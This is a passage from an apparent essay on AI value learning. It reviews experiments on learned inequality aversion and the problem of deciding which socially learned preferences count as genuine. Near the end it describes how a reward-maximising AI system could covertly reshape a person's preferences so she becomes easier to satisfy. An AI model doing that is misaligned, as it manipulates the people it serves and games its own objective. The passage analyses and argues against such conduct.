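This works well when the system can ask. When it has to act quickly or make thousands of small decisions, it still needs to predict what she would say, and a model of social preferences could help. Norms also differ between countries, so a developer would have to decide whose agreement matters. But the proposal offers a reason to use a social-preference model to anticipate a person's reaction without making it the goal that the assistant tries to maximise.

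### Fairness learned from someone else

Another option is to treat preferences that people acquire from others as real values. Most people learn what is fair from family, friends and colleagues, so excluding socially learned preferences would leave very little. An experiment on learned fairness is a useful test of this view and the alternatives.

In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025), 200 online participants first responded to ultimatum offers for themselves. They then decided on behalf of another player, the "Teacher", and saw after each decision what the Teacher would have preferred. One group's Teacher rejected only offers that gave her less than the proposer, while the other group's Teacher also rejected offers that gave her more. Finally, participants responded to offers for themselves again.

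The second group became more willing to turn down money that put them ahead. Their rejection rate for offers of 90 cents out of a dollar rose by 15 percentage points more than the first group's, and they came to see such offers as less fair. In a second experiment with 200 people, the Teacher gave feedback only on offers less extreme than 90 cents, but the rejection rate for 90-cent offers still rose by 12 points more in the second group. In the model that best fit how participants learned, they estimated the Teacher's envy and guilt weights rather than memorising a response to each offer.

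These weights had to be very large. In the ordinary Fehr–Schmidt formula, someone who refuses 70 cents because the other player would get only 30 must have a guilt weight above 1.75. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that everyone's guilt weight was below 1.

The experiments don't show that participants acquired a lasting value. The final choices came in the same session and the same game, so some participants may have done what they thought the researchers expected. The experiments also had no group with a neutral Teacher. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in the second experiment, rejections of 90-cent offers rose by 6 points in one group and fell by 6 in the other. About half of the difference between the groups therefore came from participants becoming more willing to accept.

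Still, suppose a participant does start to refuse 90 cents because she has come to think it unfair. Preference purification would require deciding whether the Teacher distorted or improved her judgment. Her earlier willingness to accept is not an obvious baseline, since she probably learned that from other people too. Bernheim and Rangel's method gives no ranking if her choices before and after count as the same decision, and it endorses both choices if they count as different decisions.

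Treating the new preference as a real value respects her current view, but this has a serious drawback when the teacher is an AI system. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system trying to maximise a person's inferred reward may do best by changing her behaviour so that she appears to want something easy to provide. If every learned preference counts as genuine, the system could do this by teaching people to be satisfied with less.

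We can address this with a standard based on roles, without deciding whether her new preference is authentic. People generally accept a teacher openly trying to change a student's view of fairness, but object when a salesperson secretly tries to change a customer's. By the same standard, an assistant could explain why someone might refuse 90 cents, but it should not quietly train her to refuse or accept in order to make her easier to please.
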